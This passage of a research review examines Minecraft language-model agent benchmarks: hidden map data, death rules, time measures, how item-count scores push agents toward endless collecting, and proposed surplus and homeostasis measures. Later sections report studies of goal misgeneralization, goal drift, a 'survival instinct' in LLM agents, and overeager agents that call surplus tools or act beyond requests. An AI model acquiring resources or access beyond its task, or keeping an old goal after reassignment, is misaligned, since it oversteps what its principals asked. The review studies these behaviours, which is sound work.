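| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 154.4 | 198.0 | 136.8 | 171.9 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 139.6 | 176.8 | 118.7 | 132.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 137.8 | 177.8 | 93.8 | 113.6 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 136.4 | 168.6 | 69.0 | 83.5 |
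| Qwen 3.8 27B | 122.0 | 157.8 | 54.5 | 74.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 46.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 | 18.8 |

The three mid-sized models (DeepSeek, Qwen 3.8 Flash and GLM) reached the diamond in 76 to 94 percent of Survival runs with the loaded map, compared with 32 to 40 percent without it. Kimi reached the diamond in 72 percent of runs without the map but had trouble finding obsidian, which it reached in 12 percent of those runs, compared with 82 percent with the map.

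Qwen 3.5 9B gained little, and its 10 extra Survival points could be due to chance. Only 2 of its 50 runs with a loaded map reached an iron pickaxe, which is needed to mine diamond, so it could rarely have used a diamond's position.

In tests of single stages, the loaded map helped DeepSeek most when it had to find a hidden target. In the five stages that require finding iron, diamonds, obsidian, a Nether fortress or the End portal, DeepSeek succeeded in 41 of 150 attempts without the map and 125 of 150 with it. In five stages with no hidden target, such as making a stone pickaxe or building a portal from supplied obsidian, it succeeded in 148 of 150 attempts without the map and 149 of 150 with it. In the remaining stage, a fight with blazes, it succeeded in 2 of 30 attempts without the map and 7 of 30 with it, because it usually died even when it could find them.

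### Opening only the tools

The two conditions differ in visibility, but the loaded map also covers a different range and keeps facts for longer. To isolate visibility, Yi and colleagues removed only the line-of-sight test from the perception-limited condition, which closed 93 percent of the Survival gap for DeepSeek and 96 percent for GLM. When they limited the loaded map to a 32-block sphere around DeepSeek's player, 98 percent of the gap remained. Voyager uses the same range, so its 32-block rule probably removes very little of the loaded map's advantage.

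Another test let the tools use the loaded map but kept the prompt and the model's own queries perception-limited. DeepSeek's score rose from 139.6 to 165.6, recovering 70 percent of the gap, and GLM recovered 98 percent. The estimates are rough, with a 95 percent interval of 48 to 92 percent for DeepSeek. Despite recovering nearly all of the gap overall, GLM reached obsidian less often than with the full loaded map (26 percent of runs against 38) and the diamond more often (88 percent against 76).

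Much of DeepSeek's gain came from one tool, which digs a tunnel until it finds a given type of block. In 737 of DeepSeek's 851 calls, the tool returned the position of a target before breaking any blocks. When Yi and colleagues limited this lookup to what the agent had seen, the recovered share fell from 70 to 48 percent.

Yi and colleagues did not measure the effect on Voyager itself. Their reference agent writes programs, as Voyager does, but has no automatic curriculum or growing skill library. Voyager cannot run unchanged in the perception-limited condition because its helpers run in a program that receives the full map data. The effect also appeared when DeepSeek played through a simpler system that calls one tool at a time, where the loaded map added 43.6 or 55.2 points, depending on the set of tools.

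The perception-limited condition is also easier than real sight. The agent sees in every direction at once, even in the dark, and receives the correct name of every visible block. When Yi and colleagues narrowed DeepSeek's view to a 110-degree cone, its score fell by 12.8 points and its diamond rate fell from 32 to 10 percent. The drop would probably be larger for an agent that relies on a camera. The agent's short memory doesn't seem to make the condition much harder, since letting DeepSeek remember blocks indefinitely raised its score by only 1.0 point, which could be chance.

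### Which items gain

In Discovery, the loaded map mostly helped the agents obtain items that depend on something hidden or moving. Yi and colleagues sorted all the items into four classes by the easiest way to get each one. The last column below covers every model except Qwen 3.5 9B, which obtained almost no items from ores or deep rock.

| Class of item | Examples | Kimi K3.1 Pro | DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | Change across five models |
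|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made from surface materials | Flower dyes, wooden slabs | 70.9 → 73.0 | 75.5 → 71.4 | −5% to +20% |
| Dropped by surface blocks | Logs, dirt | 22.6 → 24.2 | 18.2 → 20.8 | +7% to +15% |
| From creatures or loot | Books, saddles | 21.7 → 33.1 | 13.7 → 23.0 | +52% to +69% |
| From ores, deep rock, the Nether or the End | Iron tools, glowstone dust | 21.5 → 41.6 | 11.3 → 17.4 | +27% to +93% |

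Of the 35 types that Kimi gained, 20 belong to the last class and 11 come from creatures or loot. With the loaded map, DeepSeek made fewer items from surface materials, perhaps because it spent the time on other things. It also took about 20 blind digging actions per run instead of 140.

Access to hidden information affects item counts less than progress towards a diamond. With access to it, the five stronger models' item counts rose by 12 to 37 percent, while the mid-sized models' diamond rates in Survival more than doubled. Surface items already made up 63 to 79 percent of the totals when perception was limited, and an agent that cannot find ore can still craft another kind of slab.

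Giving agents ore positions did not lead them to collect more diamonds in Discovery. The share of runs with a diamond fell from 2 percent to zero for DeepSeek and from 20 to 18 percent for GLM. When a diamond counts only as one more item type, an agent may have little reason to fetch one, even if its tools can locate it.

### Death and difficulty

The game's rules affect how much an agent loses when it takes a risk. In Voyager's tests, a player who died came back to life nearby with its whole inventory. Wang and colleagues chose this rule so that exploration could continue uninterrupted. Under the game's usual rules, the player would have had to recover or replace everything it carried.

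Agents that keep their inventory after death lose little by taking risks to collect items. Under Voyager's rule, an agent that dies fighting a spider at night for string loses some time but can try again with the same sword. A revived player also normally returns with full health and a full hunger bar, so dying can even spare a starving agent from having to find food. Under normal rules, a competent player might first wait for daylight, put on armour or leave spare tools in a chest, but these precautions matter much less when players keep their items after death.

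Wang and colleagues tested Voyager without several of its components but always kept this rule, so their results do not show how many of Voyager's 63 items depended on the rule. The system also recovered the agent's crafting table and furnace after each program, so the agent did not have to make new ones.

Other papers have used quite different combinations of rules. *JARVIS-1* (2023), whose agent plays from the screen, set the game to Peaceful, which removes nearly all threats from monsters and hunger. It also let players keep their items after death and gave them permanent night vision. The night vision was meant to make the agent's behavior easier to see in recordings, but it probably also helped the agent see in caves. *OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which studied groups of agents that share what they learn, set the game to Hard but let players keep their items after death.

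| Test | Difficulty | When a player dies | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, exploration | Not stated in the paper | Revives nearby with all items | 160 prompting iterations |
| *JARVIS-1* | Peaceful | Returns to the starting point with all items | A time limit for each task |
| Yi and colleagues, Survival | Easy | Returns, but can lose items | 1 hour of game time |
| Faldor and colleagues | Easy | Returns, but drops all items | 27 hours of real time |
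| Yuan and colleagues | Hard | Keeps all items | 30 game days, or 10 hours of game time |

The harshness of a test depends on both the difficulty setting and what an agent loses when it dies. On Easy, monsters deal less damage than on Hard and hunger cannot kill a player, but an agent that dies in a lava lake can lose everything it carries. If its inventory is protected, an agent that dies the same way on Hard keeps its items and loses only time.

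Faldor and colleagues' playthrough shows how much dropping items on death can set players back and how much coming back to life helps them. The four players died 605 times, or about once every 11 minutes each. One burned to death while carrying twelve blaze powder, and the team took more than six hours to bring any back from the Nether. Another drowned with all twelve eyes of ender, and a teammate picked them up two and a half minutes before they would have vanished. The team could not have finished if each player had only one life. Players also jumped into the void at the End on purpose, because dying returned them to their beds in the ordinary world.

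EviCraft gives a rough idea of how much respawning raises success rates. When Yi and colleagues tested the iron pickaxe as a single stage, an attempt ended at the first death or after ten minutes, and nine of DeepSeek's 15 perception-limited failures were deaths. In full Survival runs, where it had an hour and could respawn, its success rate was 92 percent, compared with 50 percent in the single-stage test, though the extra time and different starting points also contributed to the difference.

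Yuan and colleagues list each agent's deaths beside its milestones, along with how many of those deaths repeated an earlier one and how much experience the agent gained per life. Readers can then distinguish an agent that reached obsidian safely from one that got there by dying repeatedly.

### Prompts, game ticks and hours

In Voyager, each program uses one prompting iteration, however long it runs. A program that spends a minute smelting five pieces of iron counts the same as one that stops immediately because of a coding error. An agent can therefore look faster by putting more work into each program.

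Suppose one agent makes a pickaxe with ten programs that run for 10 seconds each, and another uses two programs that run for 5 minutes each. The second agent is five times as fast in prompting iterations, but the first is six times as fast in game time. If each program also takes the model 30 seconds to write, the first agent needs 400 seconds of real time and the second needs 660. Voyager reached a wooden tool 15.3 times as fast as AutoGPT in prompting iterations, but the ratio in game time could be quite different.

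*OpenKAGE* counts game time and pauses the world while the model thinks, as EviCraft does, so the time it reports leaves out how long a user would have to wait for the model. Faldor and colleagues let the world keep running, and each player had a program running only about 40 percent of the time. Monsters can attack a player who is standing still while its model thinks, which may have added to the number of deaths. When the world keeps running, a faster computer could improve an agent's results even if the model made the same decisions.

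A longer time limit raises scores, but in EviCraft it did not make up for the missing map data. Doubling DeepSeek's perception-limited Survival runs from one hour to two raised its score from 139.6 to 147.0. With access to the loaded map, it scored 176.8 in one hour.

### Comparing scores from different tests

In the perception-limited condition, Kimi leads the mid-sized models by 14.8 to 18.0 Survival points. Switching to the loaded map adds 32.2 to 40.0 points to those models' scores, so each outscores perception-limited Kimi by at least 14 points. Someone who compared scores from two papers without checking which tools the agents had could easily conclude the weaker model was better.

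Item counts are less vulnerable to this mistake, at least in EviCraft. Even with limited perception, Kimi obtained more item types (136.8) than DeepSeek did with the loaded map (132.6), and the six models rank in the same order under both conditions. The mistake is still possible, though, because Qwen 3.8 27B with the loaded map scored above GLM without it.

Comparisons within one test are safer. Wang and colleagues declined to compare Voyager directly with agents that play from the screen, and they adapted AutoGPT and the other methods to Voyager's environment. Access to hidden ore positions is therefore unlikely to explain most of Voyager's lead over those methods. However, shared tools can still change the size of a lead because stronger agents make more use of them. In EviCraft, the gap between the best and worst Survival scores grew from 108 to 142 points with the loaded map.

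The same caution applies to finishing the game. Faldor and colleagues cite two other projects that reported killing the dragon in 2026. One used a single Claude Opus 5 agent with 37 high-level tools on Normal difficulty, and the other played on Peaceful in a fixed world suited to fast completion. Both projects and Faldor and colleagues' own agent killed the dragon, but this does not show which agent plays best.

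Yi and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report which facts about the world an agent can use in its prompt, queries and tools. The effects of the other settings suggest a longer list of things to disclose:

- the range of the map data, and whether solid blocks hide what is behind them
- the routines that people wrote for the agent, as distinct from those it wrote itself
- the game version, difficulty, starting items and worlds, and whether every agent had the same ones
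- what a player loses at death, where it returns, whether the attempt continues, and how often each agent died
- the time limit in prompting iterations, game time and real time, and whether the world pauses while the model thinks
- the exact instructions, including anything they reveal about scoring, such as whether oak and birch planks count separately

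## How an item score shapes the agent's goals

An agent's instructions can make the score itself its goal. Wang and colleagues measured how many different items their agent, Voyager, obtained, and the full prompts they published told it to seek out new things. The prompts also limited it mostly to tasks that could be confirmed by checking its inventory, and accepted results that exceeded a task's requirements.

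### Instructions to find new things

The curriculum prompt tells the agent to discover as many different things as possible, complete as many different tasks as possible, and become the best Minecraft player in the world. Its more detailed rules are mostly about finding and making things. The next task should be novel and interesting, and the agent should look for rare resources, upgrade its tools and discover new things. It should repeat a task only if it needs more resources for a harder one. The rules therefore encourage variety more than hoarding, since more cobblestone is neither new nor rare.

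The prompts also rule out shelters. The curriculum prompt describes the player as wanting to explore rather than stay in one place. A separate prompt, in which GPT-3.5 asks and answers background questions to help choose the next task, rules out shelters because building is too hard. A shelter made from dirt the agent already holds would take time and add nothing to the item count, but it might still be the best use of that time for a player who could lose everything by dying at night.

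The example questions in that second prompt are mostly about what the agent can get. They cover which items, ores and creatures a sparse jungle contains, how to find food there, and what to do after making a wooden pickaxe.

The curriculum also receives information about materials before the agent's condition. From the start, the prompt lists basic materials and tools, equipment, nearby blocks and the agent's position. It adds the full inventory after seven completed tasks, and health and hunger only after fifteen. Wang and colleagues introduced the information gradually so that the agent would begin with basic skills, but the curriculum therefore chooses the early tasks without information about whether the agent is starving.

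### Tasks that an inventory can confirm

The curriculum cannot propose placing, building, planting or trading tasks because the player's status does not confirm them. Its prompt lists mining, crafting, smelting, killing, cooking and equipping as examples of acceptable tasks. Mining, crafting, smelting and cooking all produce items. Killing often does too, and in one example the checker accepts rotten flesh in the agent's inventory as evidence that it has killed a zombie. The code-writing prompt also states that the final inventory will help determine whether the task has been completed.

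The ban was practical because the system received only text. It also meant that Voyager's tasks and score relied largely on the same data, because an action that didn't change the inventory was unlikely to become a task and could not raise the item count.

The restriction was broader than necessary. The checker's prompt includes an example in which the agent's task is to plant a wheat seed, and the checker confirms success from the nearby farmland and wheat. That check is weak, since the wheat could already have been growing there, but it shows that Voyager had some way to assess planting even though the curriculum could not propose it.

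Voyager's checker, like Odyssey's, counts exceeding a requirement as success. In one example, the agent has to mine three logs and passes with four, two oak and two spruce. The checker therefore gives no feedback about collecting more than the task requires.

Another example does deal with excess, but only because the inventory is filling up. The agent has to put "useless items" in a chest, and 28 of its 36 inventory slots are still in use. The checker marks the task as failed and suggests storing more items, including a copper block, diorite, granite, cobbled deepslate, feathers and leather, until only 20 slots are in use.

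All six of those items appear in the list of distinct items from Voyager's third trial, and each added one to the total. The copper block took almost two minutes of smelting, because it needs nine copper ingots and Voyager's smelting routine waits 12 seconds for each. "Useless" may be too strong, since leather makes armour, feathers make arrows, and a sensible player stores things for later. Still, Voyager's item count rose when it collected things that were described in its own prompt as not worth carrying.

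### Judging the design by item count

Wang and colleagues also used the item count to test which parts of Voyager mattered. They removed or replaced one part at a time and compared how many distinct items the agent obtained.

| Change to Voyager | Result |
|---|---|
| Random tasks from a list of 101 items | 93% fewer items |
| No self-verification | 73% fewer items |
| GPT-3.5 writes the code instead of GPT-4 | The original obtains 5.7 times as many |
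| No skill library | Progress tends to level off later in the run |
| A fixed ten-step plan for getting a diamond | Fewer items than with the automatic curriculum |

Voyager collected 63 items on average. That number would fall to about 4 with the random curriculum and about 17 without self-verification, close to the averages of 3 for ReAct and 19 for AutoGPT.

The 93 percent drop with the random curriculum is good evidence for choosing tasks in a sensible order. It does not show whether aiming for variety helps, because every task in the random curriculum is also to obtain an item.

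Removing self-verification slows the system down as well as removing feedback. The system always spends four prompting iterations on a task because it cannot detect that an earlier attempt succeeded, so it can attempt only 40 tasks in 160 iterations. The full version can move on after one successful iteration. Some of the 73 percent drop probably comes from this lost time rather than from worse programs.

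The ten-step plan shows most clearly how the choice of measure affects the result. Its steps follow the diamond chain, from mining three logs to mining a diamond. An agent that followed it perfectly would run out of tasks after collecting the twelve item types in that chain and perhaps a few others, such as dirt.

Such an agent would have a lower item count than Voyager even if it found a diamond every time. Voyager found a diamond in only one of its three trials. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the ten-step plan produced one, so their comparison cannot show which curriculum is better for getting diamonds. They also object, reasonably, that a fixed plan requires expert knowledge of Minecraft and ignores the agent's situation.

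The paper doesn't show that Wang and colleagues wrote the prompts to raise the item count. Both the prompts and the count could reflect an interest in open-ended exploration. But judging components by item count favours those that help an agent keep collecting, so a component that recognised when the agent had enough and stopped it would have looked like a mistake.

### Why a count has no stopping point

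Let H be the set of item types an agent has held. If its score is the number of types, U(H) = |H|, then any new type x raises the score by the same amount:

U(H ∪ {x}) − U(H) = 1

Each new item type adds the same amount to a unique-item count, whether it is a diamond or a birch slab and whether the agent has already held five types or five hundred. An item's usefulness affects the score only if it helps the agent obtain more types, as iron ingots do.

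Now suppose the goal is to get one diamond. The value is 1 if the agent has held a diamond and 0 if it has not:

V(H) = 1[diamond ∈ H]

Before the agent finds the diamond, other items can help by making success more likely. These include the pickaxes it needs, and also some food or a spare tool. Once it has the diamond, every further item is worth nothing:

V(H ∪ {x}) − V(H) = 0

Suppose an agent has 30 minutes left and has obtained all twelve item types in the diamond chain except the diamond, which would take 15 minutes to find. The agent could also make simple items, such as slabs and dyes, at one new type per minute. The last column subtracts 0.01 for each minute the agent spends.

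| Plan | Item types at the end | Value for the diamond goal | Value after the cost of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a diamond, then stop | 12 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Find a diamond, then make simple items | 27 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Make simple items for the full 30 minutes | 41 | 0 | −0.30 |

The item count ranks the plans in the opposite order from the last column. The plan with the highest count doesn't include searching for a diamond, and the best plan for getting one has the lowest count.

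The middle column shows that a bounded goal does not by itself give the agent a reason to stop. Stopping at the diamond has the same value as continuing for another 15 minutes, because the extra items neither add nor subtract value. The agent has a reason to stop only if using more time or materials lowers the value, or if it is instructed to stop.

With more time, an agent maximising its item count might go after diamonds too. It could craft nine kinds of diamond tools and armour, but one of each takes 35 diamonds, whereas many kinds of slab and dye require only surface materials. This is consistent with the results of EviCraft's Discovery task, where surface items made up 63 to 79 percent of the five stronger models' totals under limited perception.

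The item count technically has a maximum, because the game contains only about a thousand items. But even with the loaded map, the best model in EviCraft averaged 172 types in two hours. A time limit ends the run but gives the agent no reason to stop earlier.

### Scores in recent prompts

Yi and colleagues tell the agent in their Discovery instructions that it cannot end the run and should keep finding new item types until the run stops.

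The same instructions tell the agent that it does not need to keep its items, fill its inventory or collect many of one type. This discourages large piles of cobblestone, while the instructions still ask for unlimited variety. The agent does not know how long the run will last, so it cannot tell whether it will have time to finish a long search for diamonds. This may also lead it to favour items it can collect quickly.

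Yi and colleagues' Survival instructions also forbid ending the run early, but they direct the agent towards a fixed endpoint, activating an End portal. The milestone score cannot rise after that. In Discovery, the agent can in practice always look for another item type.

In *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026), the agent receives its score during play. A sample prompt shows that it has reached one of 24 milestones and defines the score as the number reached, in any order. The prompt includes advice to "bank" whatever is already within reach before pursuing the next milestone on the list, along with a note that a furnace needs only eight cobblestone. It also gives the number of turns since a milestone or the inventory last changed.

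This count has a maximum of 24, so it does not encourage endless collecting, but it can still affect the order in which an agent does things. An agent pursuing only a late milestone could put off making a furnace until it needed one, while an agent following this prompt would make one as soon as it could. Making the furnace early would be evidence that the agent follows instructions, but not that it has a general tendency to collect.

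### Reward, instruction and lasting tendency

The claim that item scores make agents acquisitive could mean that the score rewards collecting, that the prompt includes an instruction to collect, or that the model has developed a lasting tendency to collect, and each of these needs separate evidence.

Voyager's item count rewards collecting by definition, and its published prompts also encourage it. The other methods received an even more direct instruction to explore and get as many items as possible. AutoGPT's control program also pushed it towards new items by having it make a new plan whenever three subgoals in a row had produced none.

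Voyager cannot show that the model acquired a lasting tendency to collect items, because Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface and never updated its parameters. If someone gave the same model a different goal and a fresh prompt, its earlier collecting would not affect what it did. The published prompts also do not include a running total of distinct items, so GPT-4 did not receive the score as a reward.

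Voyager's stored programs do persist, and they could cause some surplus. One smelts five pieces of raw iron, and another mines ten blocks of cobbled deepslate. An iron pickaxe takes three ingots, so an agent that reused the smelting program for a pickaxe would have two left over. That surplus would come from a fixed number in the code, and editing the program could remove it.

To show that a model has acquired a tendency to collect, researchers would need to see it keep collecting after they remove both the instruction to collect and the reward for it. They could train one copy of a model with a reward for each new item type and another with a reward for reaching milestones. They would then give both copies a bounded task, such as fetching one diamond, without mentioning variety or rewarding extra items.

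The test should also include the original model, because it might gather more than it needs even without training on items. All three models should start with an empty conversation and no stored programs, since old instructions or code could also cause continued collecting. If all three were equally good at the task and the copy trained on items still gathered more unneeded types than the other two, that would be evidence of a lasting tendency to collect.

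### Experiments on persistent collecting

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run this test on a language-model agent rewarded for items. The closest evidence comes from much simpler agents that learn by trial and error.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents in the game Keys and Chests. The agent controls a mouse in a 13-by-13 maze, picks up keys and uses one key to open each chest. It gets one point for every chest and nothing for keys. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key was useful. The test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent needed only three keys.

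With ordinary training, agents did poorly in test mazes that had more keys than chests unless about 10 percent of the training mazes were also like this. They behaved as if their goal was to collect keys, which had worked well in most of training. This is a case of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training methods that concentrate on the mazes where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that wastes time on keys does badly when chests are scarce, so these methods should give it more practice in those mazes. The most advanced version worked even when only one maze in 100,000 had more keys than chests, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible score for each maze. When it had to estimate that score from the agent's own results,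 it did worse than ordinary training.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had already reported the same pattern. An agent trained with twice as many chests as keys learned to collect as many keys as possible and sometimes visit chests. The paper suggests that keys were an easier goal to learn because the agent came across them more often than it opened chests.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Each shield is used up when it destroys a monster, so a reserve of shields is useful only while monsters remain. In longer episodes, an agent trained in 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained in 200-step episodes. Training in 100-step episodes fixed the problem, because the agent then experienced periods with no monsters left.

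These experiments show that training can leave an agent with a habit of collecting things it no longer needs. But the agents were small networks in simple games, and the researchers did not remove a reward for collecting; in Keys and Chests, the keys never earned points. Unlike these agents, a language model receives its goal in words and may change its behavior when the words change.

Experiments on language models have tested whether an old goal persists within a single conversation. In *Technical Report* (2025), agents had the overall goal of minimising emissions but first spent some time maximising profit. The researchers then observed them for ten more steps. All the agents drifted further from the emissions goal the longer they had pursued profit, although the effect varied considerably in size between models.

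*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) had an agent maximise profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its original instructions to make it minimise emissions for ten steps, leaving the earlier messages in the conversation. Whether the agent switched to the new goal depended strongly on the model family. The agent was also under pressure throughout the experiment to act against its current goal, so the earlier steps may not have been the only cause of continued profit-seeking.

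Both experiments concern profit and emissions, not items, and neither tests whether the model's parameters change. But they suggest a problem for agents like Voyager. If someone gave Voyager a bounded goal halfway through a run, its prompt would still include a long list of completed collecting tasks, which could influence what it did next. Giving it the same goal with an empty list would show how much of any further collecting was due to the list.

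Language models may also gather resources without being told to. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), models in a simulated world with limited energy behaved in ways that helped them survive, though they had no explicit goal of surviving. They rarely ignored sources of energy. The paper suggests that the models picked up this behavior from human writing. But gathering the energy needed to stay alive is not acquisitive. The experiment would be stronger evidence of acquisitiveness if the models had kept gathering energy long after they had a safe supply.

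### Collecting as a way to learn

The best defence of Voyager's goal is that looking for new things can teach an agent skills it will need later. Wang and colleagues describe their curriculum as a form of novelty search. According to *Comparing and Combining Lexicase Selection and Novelty Search* (2019), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced this method in 2008 for problems where the obvious way to improve leads to a dead end. In a maze, for example, an agent that always moves closer to the exit can get trapped behind a wall when the correct route first leads away from the exit.

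Novelty search ignores progress towards the goal and favours behavior that differs from earlier behavior. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes the usual measure, the average distance to the k most similar behaviors:

N(b) = (1/k) Σ d(b, bᵢ)

Here b is the new behavior, b₁ to bₖ are its nearest neighbours, and d measures how different two behaviors are. A high value means the search has produced little like b before. Researchers do this because they often do not know in advance which intermediate steps will lead to an ambitious goal.

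*AI-GAs* (2019) describes a robot that gets credit for reaching new places in a simulated San Francisco. To keep finding them, it would have to learn to walk, climb stairs, open doors and cross streets. The paper also cites experiments in which novelty search solved problems that a direct search for the goal could not, and in which it taught agents ways of moving that worked in new environments.

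Voyager's results give this defence some support. Programs it had written while exploring helped it obtain four new targets faster, although it succeeded almost as often without them. The tech tree also resembles the San Francisco example, at least at first. An agent that keeps looking for new items will soon run out of things it can pick up by hand and have to learn to make tools.

However, the defence depends on how researchers measure difference. In novelty search, the measured distance between behaviors can be large for a new skill and small for a slight variation, whereas an item count treats all new item types as equally different. *Agent Spaces* (2021) points out that the diversity novelty search achieves depends on which behaviors the researcher chooses to treat as different. Researchers who use an item count largely adopt Minecraft's list of item names for that purpose.

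*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* notes that novelty search can also become unproductive when there are too many ways to be different. Later methods, known as quality diversity, combine novelty with performance. One of them, MAP-Elites, divides possible behaviors into groups and looks for the best performer in each. A Minecraft version could measure how well the agent did in groups such as mining, farming and fighting. Making another kind of slab would then raise the score only if it helped the agent do better in one of those groups.

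Gathering materials before knowing the goal can also be sensible, because some are useful for almost everything. All four of Voyager's new targets (a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a lava bucket and a compass) normally require wood, stone and iron. An agent that collected some of each before learning its target would have wasted little effort. While exploring, Voyager also picked up a snowball and an azure bluet, a flower, which would not have helped with any of the four.

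## Measuring surplus and the ability to stop

An agent that mines thirty pieces of iron for a pickaxe scores the same on success rate as one that mines only the three it needs, so researchers have to score what an agent gathers separately from whether it succeeds.

### A surplus ratio

One simple measure is the share of an agent's gathered materials that its goal did not call for. For each type of material i, let aᵢ be the number of units the agent gathers, qᵢ the number the goal requires and rᵢ a sensible reserve. The surplus ratio is

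R = Σ max(0, aᵢ − qᵢ − rᵢ) / Σ aᵢ

Any item outside the prerequisite set has qᵢ = 0. The sums cover only what the agent takes from the world, because including crafted items would count the same wood several times, as logs, planks and sticks.

An iron pickaxe takes 4 logs, 11 blocks of cobblestone and 3 pieces of raw iron in all, as on the route to a diamond. This example assumes that a sensible reserve is 8 more blocks of cobblestone, for a spare stone pickaxe and for blocking off lava, plus 4 pieces of food. The table applies the formula to two invented agents that both make the pickaxe. The formula and all the figures are illustrative, not benchmark results.

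| Material | Required | Reserve | Agent A gathers | A's surplus | Agent B gathers | B's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 20 | 16 |
| Cobblestone | 11 | 8 | 20 | 1 | 64 | 45 |
| Raw iron | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| Food | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Flowers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 18 | 12 | 32 | 2 | 110 | 80 |

Agent A has a surplus ratio of 6 percent (2 of 32 units), and agent B has a ratio of 73 percent (80 of 110). Their unique-item counts would hardly differ. If all the food is of one type and all the flowers are of another, A has held 12 types of item and B has held 13.

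Researchers should report the surplus ratio beside the success rate and never combine the two. If they subtracted the surplus ratio from the success rate, an agent that succeeds in 90 percent of runs with a surplus ratio of 50 percent would score 40, the same as an agent that succeeds in 40 percent of runs and gathers nothing extra. Someone who needs a pickaxe would much prefer the first agent, because it succeeds more than twice as often.

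The total surplus is also worth reporting, because the ratio hardly changes once the surplus is large. If 30 units are useful, an agent that gathers 1,000 extra has a ratio of 97 percent, and one that gathers 10,000 extra has 99.7 percent.

Two features of Minecraft complicate the count of surplus items. A player who tunnels towards iron picks up cobblestone by walking over the broken blocks, so some surplus is a by-product of the route. An agent that dies and loses its iron also has to mine more. Researchers can add lost items to the required quantities, but they should then report the losses too, or a careless agent would just get a larger allowance.

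### Excess tool calls

A similar measure already exists for agents that look up private data. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OverAct*, gave seven language models requests in eight areas such as banking and healthcare, with six tools available in each. A request to check a balance needs one tool, but an agent might also retrieve the customer's transactions and card details. For each request, the researchers identified the smallest sufficient set of tools and calculated a scope inflation ratio:

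SIR = |tools called| / |tools needed|

If an agent calls every tool it needs and its inflation ratio is 2, half of the tools it called were surplus. The seven models' average ratios ranged from 1.18 to 2.39. DeepSeek-v3 had the lowest ratio, but it also called the smallest share of the tools that the requests needed, so it may have called too few tools of every kind. Choosing a model by inflation ratio alone would have meant picking the one most likely to leave the job unfinished. GLM-5.2 called the largest share of the needed tools and had a ratio of 1.96.

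Zhang and colleagues also wrote each request in precise, moderate and vague versions that needed the same tools. Models made almost exactly the minimum number of calls for precise requests and about 2.7 times the minimum for vague ones. Human raters judged 93 percent of the extra calls unwanted when the request was precise, but 64 percent when it was vague. Some apparent excess may therefore be a reasonable guess at what the user meant. "Make one iron pickaxe" is a better test of surplus than "get ready to go mining" because the vaguer request could justify a chest full of supplies.

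### One agent, four instructions

A single task cannot show whether an agent adjusts its gathering to its goal. A better experiment would give the same agent four different instructions in the same world:

- obtain as many types of item as possible in an hour
- make one iron pickaxe
- keep 20 logs in a chest, from which the researcher removes four logs on ten occasions
- walk to a tower 300 blocks away, along a route that needs no items

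An agent is competent if it succeeds at all four instructions. The instruction to collect widely has no natural threshold for success, so the researcher has to set one in advance, such as 40 item types. An agent is acquisitive if its gathering does not decrease when it needs less.

The next table continues the example of agents A and B, again with invented figures. Both succeed at everything.

| Instruction | Units needed, with reserve | Agent A gathers | Agent B gathers |
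|---|---|---|---|
| Collect widely | No limit | 400 | 420 |
| Make an iron pickaxe | 30 | 32 | 110 |
| Keep the chest stocked | 64 | 66 | 190 |
| Walk to the tower | 4 | 3 | 95 |

The first row doesn't measure acquisitiveness because its instruction sets no limit. In the other rows, agent A gathers close to what it needs, while agent B always gathers at least 80 units too many. The walk to the tower is the clearest case because the only sensible thing to gather is a little food. An agent that never gathered anything would look restrained on the walk but would fail the other three tasks.

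In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) test coding agents on a comparable case. In one scenario, the user only asks questions about the code, so any change the agent makes goes beyond the request.

The agent in this experiment should be able to end the run, unlike Voyager, whose curriculum always generates another task. The researcher should record how much the agent gathers after meeting its goal. Each run should start from the same saved world with an empty conversation, and the researcher should do enough runs to average out luck.

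### Holding a quantity at a target

The instruction to keep a chest stocked resembles homeostasis, in which a body keeps a variable such as temperature within a healthy range. Overfilling the chest is then as much a failure as letting it run low.

*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) describes tests of this kind on a small grid containing food and other objects. More food is always better in one test, while in another the agent loses points when it has eaten too little or too much. A program with handwritten rules for the tests provides an approximate upper limit on the score. The table shows average scores from the paper's 2025 revision.

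| Test | Handwritten rules | GPT-4o mini | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More food is always better | 19.90 | 19.95 | 0.85 |
| Food must stay within a range | 8.20 | −92.75 | −90.75 |
| Food and drink must stay within a range; gold is unlimited | 16.73 | −169.05 | −177.25 |

GPT-4o mini matched the handwritten rules when it could eat without limit, but did slightly worse than random actions when it had to keep its food level within a range. Agents trained by trial and error for about a million steps also scored around −90 on that test when the layout varied.

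The evidence about language models is limited, because GPT-4o mini was tested only once on each task, for 400 steps. The averages also combine the penalties for hunger and overeating, although the environment records them separately. A score of −92.75 therefore shows that the model failed to stay within the range, but not that it ate too much.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, removed the map and ran ten trials of 100 steps with each of two models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. At each step, the model chose how much to consume, and its internal level changed as follows:

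Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + aₜ + Δₜ

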